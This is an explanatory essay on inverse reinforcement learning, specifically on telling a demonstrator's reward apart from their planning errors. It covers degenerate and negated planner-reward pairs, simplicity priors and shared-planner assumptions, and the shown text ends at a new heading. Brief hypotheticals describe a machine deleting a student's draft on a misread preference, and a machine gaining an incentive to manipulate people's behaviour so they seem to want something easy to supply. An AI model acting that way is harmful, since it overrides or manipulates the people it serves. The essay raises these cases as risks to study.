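# Telling a demonstrator's reward from its planning errors: shared planners, calibration tasks and varied environments

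## Rewards, planners and environments

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person, animal or program wants from what it does. Scientists use it to study behaviour, and engineers use it to give machines goals that are hard to write down. The inference needs some account of how wants lead to actions, because people often fail to get what they want. If that account is in doubt, the same behaviour can support very different conclusions about what the person wants.

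Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the time needed, a common error that psychologists call the planning fallacy. Hardly anyone would take the behaviour at face value and conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. But the behaviour alone does not prove the obvious explanation, because a student who overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later could have acted in the same way.

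The choice of explanation matters once a machine acts on it. An assistant program that attributes the student's behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### What the observer knows and does not know

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour we observe. They act in an environment w, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Shah and colleagues' running example is a small grid. The states are the squares, the actions are staying put or stepping in one of four directions, and every step has some chance of slipping sideways.

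A reward function r assigns each state, or each pair of state and action, a number that measures how much the demonstrator wants it. On the grid, a few squares have positive numbers and a few have negative ones. An environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. The observer sees a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

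Between the reward and the policy stands the planner, written D. It is the procedure that takes an environment and a reward and produces a policy:

π = D(w, r)

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put all of a person's rationality and biases into this one object, D. It includes forgetfulness, impatience and false beliefs, such as the student's belief that pages accumulate twice as fast as they really do. The true rate is a fact about w. On the grid, a short-sighted planner looks only a few steps ahead and heads for the nearest good square, even when a much better one lies further off. An overconfident planner underestimates the chance of slipping and takes the short path along the edge of the bad squares.

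The planner D is defined for every environment and every reward in its range, so it specifies what the demonstrator would do even in environments they have never encountered and with rewards they have never had. The observer sees D's output for only one reward, or a few.

The observer knows w and π and wants to find r. If the observer also knows D, the task is to invert it. If D is unknown too, there are two unknowns and only one equation, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without further assumptions every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

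### The usual assumption: optimal behaviour plus noise

Most work in IRL avoids the difficulty by assuming a particular planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Later authors mostly allow mistakes but treat them as random noise around the best action.

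Making this precise takes a measure of how good an action is, and immediate reward will not do, since a poor step now may open the way to something better. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The discount factor describes the demonstrator's patience, so it belongs more naturally with the planner than with the states and actions, where many papers list it.

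The softmax rule turns Q-values into probabilities:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Here ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the sum over all actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature λ sets how random the choices are. Suppose the student can start a paper six weeks ahead, with a Q-value of 2, or four weeks ahead, with a Q-value of 1. At λ = 1 the student picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.25 the figure is 98 per cent, and at λ = 5 it is 55 per cent, not far from a coin toss. (Some authors write the rule with a factor β that multiplies Q, which is 1/λ.)

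Two easily confused planners use this rule. The Boltzmann planner applies it to the ordinary Q-value from the Bellman equation above. That Q-value is calculated as if every later choice will be perfect, so a Boltzmann demonstrator can make a mistake at the current step but plans as if they will make none later.

The entropy-regularised planner is more consistent. It maximises expected reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy at each step, entropy being a standard measure of randomness, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the policy that results. It has the same softmax form, but with a "soft" Q-value in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

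Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) · λ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′,a′)/λ)

The smoothed maximum always exceeds the true maximum, and the gap is larger when several actions are nearly as good as the best. States that leave room for error therefore gain value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train.

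The two planners can behave differently even when the reward is the same. Suppose, with λ = 1 and no discounting, that the fast route leads to a station where one choice is worth 10 and the other 0, and the direct route leads to a station where both choices are worth 9.5. The ordinary Q-values are 10 and 9.5, so a Boltzmann traveller takes the fast route 62 per cent of the time. The soft Q-values are about 10.0 and 10.2, so an entropy-regularised traveller takes it only 45 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the wrong planner will misjudge what the traveller wants, even though both planners count as "noisily optimal".

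The two planners give identical probabilities in a one-step choice because there are no later steps to value, so both kinds of Q-value equal the immediate reward. They also converge as λ approaches zero, when each almost always takes the best action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the entropy-regularised form also appears in economists' models of dynamic discrete choice.

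According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume an optimal, a Boltzmann or an entropy-regularised demonstrator. None of these models produces the planning fallacy. Under the softmax rule the better action is always more probable, so noise can explain occasional lapses but not a consistent error. Suppose the student above, with λ = 1, starts four weeks ahead for ten papers in a row. If the student prefers starting earlier by one unit, the chance of this run is about two in a million. If they prefer starting four weeks ahead by one unit, it is about 4 per cent. An observer who trusts the softmax rule will therefore conclude, with great confidence, that the student prefers to start late.

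Researchers nonetheless still use the assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bases its main analysis on an entropy-regularised expert whose temperature the observer knows. Others continue to question the assumption, and not only because of psychological biases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) starts from the observation that a demonstrator may still be learning the task while the observer collects data, and so may act badly at first for reasons unrelated to what they want.

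### Identifiability

More data helps with only part of the problem. If the demonstrator keeps returning to state s, the share of visits on which they choose action a converges to π(a|s), and Cao and colleagues point out that long enough observation therefore reveals the whole policy. It can also reveal the transition probabilities. But further observation of the same policy doesn't help with inferring the reward from that policy.

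The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 and separated the errors caused by a finite sample from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations, as Basse and Bojinov (2020) recount in *A general theory of identification*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the same distinction and adds that identification is often the bigger difficulty. For example, if an instrument reports only the sum of two weights, repeated readings can determine that sum to any precision but can never reveal either weight.

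A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The demonstrator's reward r is therefore identifiable if all planner–reward pairs that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed policies have the same reward. The planner D may still be uncertain, but this does not matter to someone who only wants to know what the demonstrator wants.

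Adding 5 to every reward changes no choice under any of the planners above, so no amount of behaviour could reveal the constant, and nobody's preferences depend on it. Researchers therefore usually relax the definition and speak of identifying a reward "up to a constant", or up to some other difference that they name in advance. Whether a difference is harmless depends on how the observer intends to use the reward.

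Identifiability also depends on the stated assumptions. Under weak assumptions, the data may be consistent with many rewards, while stronger assumptions may leave only one. Manski warns that researchers like definite answers and may adopt assumptions they cannot defend in order to get them. An assumption about the planner can make a reward identifiable and still be false, in which case more data only makes the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

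### Why infer a reward at all

An observer who knows the demonstrator's policy can predict everything the demonstrator will do in the observed environment and could copy it, but copying fails when the environment changes. If somebody blocks a corridor on the grid, a copy of the old policy keeps walking into the obstacle, while a planner given the reward can look for another route. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the practical example of demonstrations recorded in a simulator for a robot that must work in the real world. Cao and colleagues trace the point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model built on the old rules will mispredict their behavior.

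The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another. Recommending routes with this learned reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Predicting the demonstrator's behaviour in a new environment w′ requires both the planner and the reward, because that behaviour will be D(w′, r). Helping the demonstrator requires only the reward, because a better planner can do the planning. For example, we would predict that the student will start the next paper too late again, but advise them to start earlier. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction. An inferred reward that misrepresents the demonstrator's intentions is acceptable to somebody who uses IRL only to imitate, provided that the imitation works, but not to somebody who wants to know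 the intentions. A wrong planner and a wrong reward whose errors cancel will predict the observed behaviour perfectly, but the errors no longer cancel when a competent planner uses that reward.

Researchers have tried three ways of ruling out such pairs. The shared-planner strategy assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way across many similar tasks, so a planner proposed to explain behaviour in one task must also explain it in the others. In the calibration strategy, the observer first learns the planner from tasks whose reward is already known, such as a game the demonstrator is trying to win, and then turns to tasks where the reward is unknown. The varied-environments strategy keeps the reward fixed and changes the transition probabilities, as when a robotics laboratory alters the weight or friction of the objects an operator has to move.

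## How a wrong planner and a wrong reward can fit perfectly

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, the observer already knows the environment and the demonstrator's entire policy, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. Any planner and reward that together produce the policy form a compatible pair, and there are far too many such pairs. Since the environment stays fixed for most of the argument, D(r) will stand for D(w, r).

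### Every reward fits

Theorem 1 in their paper, that every reward fits, has a one-line proof. Given any policy π and any reward r, let D be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then D(r) = π.

The student who misses the deadline could therefore want anything, as long as their planner makes them start a month ahead whatever they want. Such a planner is implausible, but it is consistent with everything the student does. The theorem also covers planners. Any planner that can produce π from at least one reward is compatible with π, so the behaviour rules out only planners that could not produce it from any reward.

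Suppose somebody chooses between A and B every day and picks A 88 per cent of the time. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of a one-step choice (the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) equal (r(A) − r(B))/λ. Here they are log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The behaviour determines this ratio, but not the reward difference or λ separately.

| Planner | r(A) − r(B) | Share choosing A | What a helper should pick for this person |
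|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 2 | 88% | A |
| Softmax, λ = 2 | 4 | 88% | A |
| Softmax, λ = −1 | −2 | 88% | B |
| Picks A 88% of the time whatever the reward | any number | 88% | impossible to tell |

The reward differences of 2 and 4 both describe a person who prefers A. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is optimal, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat this ambiguity of scale as harmless, though it matters more to a helper who has to weigh this person's wants against someone else's. A negative temperature, by contrast, reverses the softmax rule so that the person picks worse options more often, which means someone who mostly takes A actually wants B.

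Watching the same person in other environments does not help by itself, because a planner that ignores its reward can return whatever policy the observer sees in each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with an ambiguity that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh described in 2016, which remains even when the observer knows the demonstrator is optimal. An observer can remove that ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics.

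### The degenerate pairs

Theorem 1 allows any reward, but some wrong planner-reward pairs deserve attention because anyone can build them mechanically from the policy. For simplicity, let the policy π choose one action π(s) in each state s.

The indifferent planner returns the demonstrator's policy π for every reward, and it is naturally paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It produces π when paired with the reward r_π, which is 1 for the action the demonstrator takes and 0 for every other action. An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, produces π when paired with −r_π.

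The anti-greedy pair is an instance of a general trick. For any planner D, define its negation −D by (−D)(r) = D(−r). Then

(−D)(−r) = D(r) = π

so if the true planner and reward fit the behaviour, a planner that gets everything backwards fits just as well with the opposite reward. The identity holds in every environment.

A machine helping the student would act very differently under these rewards. Zero reward would give it no reason to do anything. r_π would lead it to make the student start too late again, because this reward favors only what the student already does, mistakes included. −r_π would lead it to steer the student away from every habit they have, good or bad. The negation of the true reward would lead it to make the student's life worse by the student's own standards.

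Wrong pairs can also look more plausible. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, imagines a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One theory is that the person would prefer to drink less coffee but is too weak-willed to cut down. Another is that the person is making a mistake by avoiding heroin, because they would want it after trying it. Either theory can fit the person's behaviour exactly when combined with a suitable account of their irrationality.

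Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his manner that he does hold them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

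### What acting on the wrong reward can cost

Suppose a machine follows some policy π′ on the demonstrator's behalf. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable result and its own:

Reg(π′, r) = V*(r) − V(π′, r)

Here V(π′, r) is the total reward that π′ can expect to earn, and V*(r) is the most that any policy could earn. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on regret in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an observer who knows nothing about the planner. For every policy π′,

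max over r of Reg(π′, r) ≥ ½ × (max over all policies and all r of Reg)

Whatever the machine does, there is some reward it cannot rule out under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The negation trick shows that the machine's regret can be at least half the maximum possible. Let r be the reward with the widest gap, M, between the values of the best and worst policies. Under r, the machine's regret is how far its policy's value falls below the best policy's. Under −r, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regret is how far its policy's value under r lies above the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

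Suppose the rewards for A and B range from −1 to 1. The largest possible loss is 2, which comes from taking B when A is worth 1 and B is worth −1. A machine that always takes A could also lose 2, because the person might really want B. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected loss of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less. A policy chosen only to minimise the worst-case expected loss would therefore ignore the 88 per cent and toss the coin.

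This is a bound on the worst case, and it is no forecast of what will happen. An observer who is willing to say in advance which planners are likely can do better than a coin. The formula for the probability of the behaviour given a reward makes the dependence plain:

P(π|r) = Σ P(π|r, D) P(D)

The sum over planners can't be computed without P(D), the observer's prior over them. Suppose the observer starts out 99 per cent sure that λ = 1 and 1 per cent sure that λ = −1, and considers reward differences of 2 and −2 equally likely. Once it is clear that the person picks A 88 per cent of the time, the odds that they want A are 99 to 1. The odds stay there after a million more choices, because λ = 1 with a difference of 2 and λ = −1 with a difference of −2 predict every choice equally well.

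The problem gets worse if the machine can influence the person. Suppose somebody sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. They may be a rational buyer who now wants it, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine which assigns even a small probability to the rational-buyer explanation may have an incentive to change people's behaviour so that they appear to want something easy to supply.

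### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner with a copy of the demonstrator's whole behaviour written into it, even though such a planner looks like the kind of explanation the razor should remove. Preferring simpler explanations usually resolves the ambiguity in results like Theorem 1. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists sensibly draw a smooth one.

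They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object's description. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a line or two of code to the policy. The indifferent planner ignores its input and runs the policy. The reward r_π runs the policy and checks whether the action matches, and the greedy planner is a loop that finds the action with the largest reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

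To make "about" precise, they list six basic operations: attach the zero reward to a planner, attach the greedy planner to a reward, apply a planner to a reward, negate both halves of a pair, turn a policy into its indifferent planner, and turn a policy into r_π. Chains of these operations convert any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. They call a programming language c-reasonable if neither any of these chains nor negating a pair adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest program.

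Every degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum length, because applying the chain that leads to it from the simplest compatible pair adds at most c bits (Proposition 7). The true pair (D, r) and its negation (−D, −r) also differ in length by at most c bits, because negating twice gives back the original pair (Proposition 8).

Both propositions depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward, while every other pair needs an enormous program, and the argument would fail in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This does little to weaken their argument, because the designer of the rigged language would already have to know the true planner and reward.

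The size of c matters more. The usual way of turning program length into probability halves the weight with each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. If the true pair were the simplest, the razor could strongly favour it over degenerate pairs that are only slightly longer. To conclude that the razor misleads the observer, one must also believe that the true pair is well above the minimum length. That claim is their Conjecture 9, which they argue for but do not prove. It concerns the "reasonable" pair, meaning the one that agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong.

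Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a reasonable planner-reward pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring bias. A reasonable planner has to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under r_π, for instance, the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and that people revise them in response to arguments, so a reasonable pair seems to include choices that the policy does not determine. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

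This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but a human policy is complicated too, and the conjecture is about the difference in complexity between them. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later restatement, Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains much information unrelated to preferences. Armstrong replied that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

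I don't think that reply settles the matter. A spreadsheet's formulas contain information that its totals lack, yet the shortest way to write down ten thousand totals may be to write down the formulas. Likewise, if brains produce behaviour by running something like a planner on something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain the reasonable pair. Conjecture 9 therefore rests partly on an assumption about how brains work. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the negated pair is almost as simple as the reasonable one, because changing a program to search for the smallest value instead of the largest takes only a few characters.

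Physicists rely on simplicity with great success when they explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, although they too could put everything into one half, with a law that lists every event. Their success may also seem to count against the argument. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. This theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so it hardly matters which one an engineer believes. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, yet lead to vastly different outcomes when a machine maximises them. Physicists can also start the same apparatus from a new initial state and see whether the laws still hold. An observer can rarely give a person a new reward and watch what happens, though calibration tasks come close.

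### Attempts to repair the razor

One proposal is to penalise running time as well as length. The greedy planner has to compute the reward of every action, and r_π runs the whole policy each time, so on the grid, with its five actions, the pair takes about five times as long as the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent planner never evaluates its reward, so it takes no extra time. They also sketch a way to speed up the greedy pair. If planners receive rewards as source code, a greedy planner can detect that r_π is built directly from a policy and run that policy once. One standard measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, so a factor of five adds about 2.3 bits and the speed-up is hardly needed.

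Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be and the zero reward is the simplest reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs built from the policy. However, an observer can still divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion by splitting the states into two groups and using the indifferent planner and zero reward in one group and the greedy planner and r_π in the other. The requirement also fails to exclude (−D, −r), whose planner and reward are about as complex as those of the true pair.

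A stricter rule would accept a reward only if it is much shorter than the policy and the policy does unusually well by it. That excludes r_π, which is about as long as the policy; the zero reward, by which all policies do equally well; and the negated reward, by which the policy does badly. But the rule does this by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Vanessa Kosoy's plan for a helpful AI, which *PreDCA* summarises, likewise begins by characterising what makes something an agent with a utility function. The machine then tries to maximise the user's utility function.

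### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. In practice, a method must either assume a model of the demonstrator's behaviour or learn one from data, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) put it in *Supervised Reward Inference*.

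How much an observer can learn about the reward depends on how much they assume about the demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who assumes only that the demonstrator has "no regret", meaning that the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, this observer can learn the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions compare. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator, they can bound the error in the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the demonstrator visited each state.

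A normative assumption can be much simpler than the planner and reward it selects. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a short program that scans an agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to histories and a part that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both and can verify that the agent acts by running the second on the first, it returns the numbers as the reward. The agent's code might be millions of times longer than the scanner. Inspecting Alice's algorithm in the same way would show whether she estimates her chances in the poker hand from the cards or from Bob's manner. No scanner can work on every program, and this one would find nothing in a human brain, which has no such neatly separated parts. Even in Alice's case, the observer has to trust that a variable with a name like "win probability" really represents that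 probability.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for learning people's preferences from a few labelled examples. In the optimistic scenario, programmers tell a machine that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. The machine can then treat psychology papers and novels as information about preferences, rather than just more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences do not separate cleanly. Anchoring, for example, resembles a taste for certain foods more than it resembles hindsight bias, so the machine goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples.

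In a reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences, and such a gap may point to a bias. He accepted that the machine would still need some labels. Giving approval is also behaviour, and Theorem 1 does not rule out a wrong planner that fits both people's actions and their approvals.

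### How people read each other

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Theorem 1 applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from an evolved "empathy machine". We predict other people by treating them as versions of ourselves, and our goals evolved together with our ways of predicting behaviour. This makes it easy for us to see a person as wanting good things and sometimes failing, but this interpretation may be very complicated for an observer without that machinery.

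The post answers an objection from a reader, Veedrac, who accepted that simplicity cannot separate two mathematical functions from their negations. But Veedrac argued that a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome might still be simpler than one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails. Veedrac added that people have feelings, and that anyone who thinks he has no preference for a happy life over agony is wrong about a fact. This argument appeals to evidence outside the policy, which the theorem does not cover and which could also help in the poker example. It is still disputed whether an observer who understood every detail of a brain would have to see certain states as wanting, or would need a further assumption to call them that. Armstrong denies that a generic outsider would find any particular set of preferences in us. He thinks it is enough that we can work out our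 preferences by our own standards, provided that we can get a machine to divide our behaviour into wants and mistakes the way we do.

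## What one shared planner rules out

Theorem 1 relies on a planner made to order for a single policy. Such planners might fail once the observer has seen the same person do many different things. Shah and colleagues build on this hope. Their first assumption is that the demonstrator "plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments". If the observer watches tasks 1 to n, a single planner D produces every policy:

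π_i = D(w_i, r_i) for i = 1, …, n

The observer knows each environment w_i and each policy π_i, and wants to find the rewards r_i.

Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. People may well plan the same way across variations of one task, but they probably use different rules of thumb in different domains, and so have different biases. The student who underestimates how long a paper will take may be good at judging how long dinner will take. An observer who assumes one planner for both tasks would have to attribute the difference to the student's preferences, and might conclude that the student likes finishing papers late but dislikes serving dinner late.

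Even if the assumption holds, it is unclear what "the same planner" means. Rohin Shah, interviewed about the work by Filan (2020), said he could not write down a formal definition. A planner could contain a list of environments with a policy for each and return whichever policy applies, and it would technically be one planner that works everywhere. Shah's answer was that the observer has to prefer simple planners, much as scientists have to dismiss the idea that an invisible god will turn off the sun tomorrow. In the code, this preference came from using one neural network for all the tasks, since such networks tend towards simple solutions.

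### Three ways to collect the data

What a shared planner rules out depends on what changes between tasks. In a varied-task design, both the environment and the reward change, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments on thousands of random grids. In a fixed-reward design, the demonstrator pursues one reward in several environments. Villin and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator with different road conditions. In a fixed-environment design, only the rewards differ, as when commuters with different tastes use one rail network. The shared-planner assumption is stronger when the demonstrators are different people, because they must all plan alike.

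The table shows which wrong pairs survive when the demonstrator's policies differ between tasks.

| Wrong pair | Varied tasks | Fixed reward | Fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup planner, any reward | survives if no environment repeats | survives | fails |
| Greedy planner, a tailor-made reward for each policy | survives | fails | survives |
| Negated planner, negated rewards | survives | survives | survives |

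### Planners that ignore the reward

The lookup planner fails if the data include two different policies for the same environment. If one commuter usually takes the fast train and another usually takes the quiet one, no planner that ignores rewards can return both policies for the same network. If each environment appears only once, the data can't rule out the lookup planner.

Preferring simpler explanations can then help, but only if the observer penalises the right thing. A penalty on the total length of the planner and the rewards barely separates the lookup planner from the true one. The lookup planner can contain a copy of the true planner and a list of the true rewards, and compute each policy from them instead of storing it. Paired with a reward of zero, it is barely longer than the true planner and rewards together. This extends Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about a single policy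 to many policies.

A penalty on the planner alone works better, because the lookup planner has to store another reward for each new task, while the true planner stores nothing extra. Shah and colleagues penalised large weights in the network representing the planner but did not penalise the rewards. They used 8,000 demonstrations on random grids with seven rewarded squares each, so a lookup planner would have had to store about 56,000 squares.

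The penalty is weaker when the demonstrator has the same reward in every environment. A planner can have the demonstrator's true goal built in and ignore the reward it receives, so that reward could be anything. Such a planner stores only one reward, however many environments the observer adds, and it predicts the demonstrator correctly even in untested environments.

### Planners that hardly plan

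Penalising only the planner still favours the greedy planner, which stays the same in every task. If rewards can depend on actions and differ between tasks, the observer can give each task its own r_π, the reward built from the policy observed there. The greedy planner then fits any number of tasks and satisfies the shared-planner assumption.

The greedy planner fails when one reward has to explain different policies. Suppose the demonstrator turns right at a square, but turns left there once the corridor is blocked. For a greedy planner to make both choices, turning right must have the higher reward in the first environment and the lower reward in the second, which one reward cannot do. If the two actions had equal rewards, the planner could make both choices only if the way it broke ties depended on the environment.

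Shah and colleagues exclude the greedy pair differently. In their experiments, the reward depends only on the state, so every action in a square earns the same immediate reward. However, this does not exclude a planner that looks one step ahead. Let V(s) be the highest Q-value available in state s. When rewards depend only on the state, the Bellman equation implies that the best action has the highest expected V at the next step. With V as its reward, the one-step planner therefore copies an optimal demonstrator exactly in every task.

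This wrong reward is less absurd than most, but it treats means as ends. The approach to a bridge has a high V because it leads somewhere good. A machine that took V as the reward would still value the approach after the bridge had collapsed.

### Why more tasks are never enough

No design rules out the negated pair, because negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. Shah and colleagues accept that their first assumption does not rule it out.

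Negation is one case of a general construction. Let φ be any one-to-one rule that turns each reward function into another, and let φ⁻¹ be the rule that reverses it. Define a new planner and new rewards:

D′(w, r) = D(w, φ⁻¹(r))

r′_i = φ(r_i)

The new planner translates its reward back and then does what the true planner would do. In task i,

D′(w_i, r′_i) = D(w_i, φ⁻¹(φ(r_i))) = D(w_i, r_i) = π_i

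so the relabelled planner and rewards reproduce all the data. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of tasks. D′ is a single planner, so it satisfies the shared-planner assumption whenever D does. Because φ is one-to-one, tasks that had the same reward before relabelling still have the same reward, and tasks that had different rewards still have different ones. The relabelled pair therefore fits all three designs.

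Relabelling can replace the true rewards with almost anything, because for any two lists of n different rewards, some one-to-one rule turns one list into the other. If the observer allows every planner, even a thousand tasks reveal at most which tasks have the same reward, not what those rewards are.

When each environment can have its own reward, φ can also vary by environment. Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, and let φ_w replace each reward r with its Q-values in environment w. The map φ_w is one-to-one because the Bellman equation recovers r from the Q-values. The relabelled planner applies the softmax rule directly to the reward it receives, without planning. It is a noisy version of the greedy planner and much simpler than the true planner.

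This explains why the greedy planner fails when the reward is fixed. The same reward has different Q-values in different environments, so the relabelled demonstrator would no longer have a single reward across them. Observing a demonstrator with one reward in several environments therefore rules out relabellings that change the reward differently in each environment, but not those that change it the same way everywhere, such as negation.

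Shah's comparison with the invisible god therefore covers only part of the problem. Simplicity is a good reason to reject a planner with thousands of grids written into it, but a relabelled planner can be at least as simple as the true one. The problem also appeared in practice when Shah and colleagues trained a planner and rewards together from a random start. The result predicted moves on rearranged grids better than any other method they tried, but planning with its rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum.

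### Which planners the observer allows

The shared-planner assumption therefore helps only if the observer also restricts which planners are possible. The restriction rules out a relabelling if it excludes the relabelled planner D′.

The first case is scaling, where φ doubles every reward. Suppose the observer allows entropy-regularised planners with any positive temperature. D′ halves the reward it receives and then plans at temperature λ. Halving the rewards has the same effect on the policy as doubling the temperature, so D′ is the entropy-regularised planner with temperature 2λ. The observer allows that planner too, so no number of tasks can determine the scale of the rewards.

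If the observer allows only λ = 1, this assumption excludes the relabelled planner and fixes the reward's scale, even if the true λ is different. Villin and colleagues point out that, in every environment, this planner's policies depend on the reward only through r/λ. An observer who assumes the wrong temperature therefore recovers a rescaled reward, and further demonstrations do not correct the scale.

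For negation, φ(r) = −r and the relabelled planner is the entropy-regularised planner with temperature −λ, which prefers worse actions. Requiring λ to be positive excludes this planner. Two businesses, one optimising for profit and the other "anti-optimising for negative profit", would behave the same way, but an adviser who tried to give both owners what they want would help one to make money and the other to lose it. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposed this pair and doubted that there was any relevant difference between them. The reply appealed to a strong prior that people optimise for things they want, which is an assumption about planners.

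Assuming that all tasks share one planner helps a lot when the set of possible planners is restricted. Suppose the observer watches a person do ten tasks and allows entropy-regularised planners with any positive or negative temperature. If each task could have a different planner, the sign of each reward could be right or wrong independently, and 1,024 combinations of signs would fit the behaviour. With one shared planner, only two combinations fit, because the signs are either all right or all wrong. If the observer knows what the person prefers in one task, that determines the signs for the other nine.

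A shared temperature similarly lets an observer compare the sizes of reward gaps. Suppose somebody picks A over B 88 per cent of the time and C over D 73 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are about 2 and 1. If the temperature is the same for both choices, the reward gap between A and B is about twice the gap between C and D, whatever the temperature is. If each choice could have its own temperature, the observer could not compare the sizes of the two gaps.

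### Sharing rewards instead of planners

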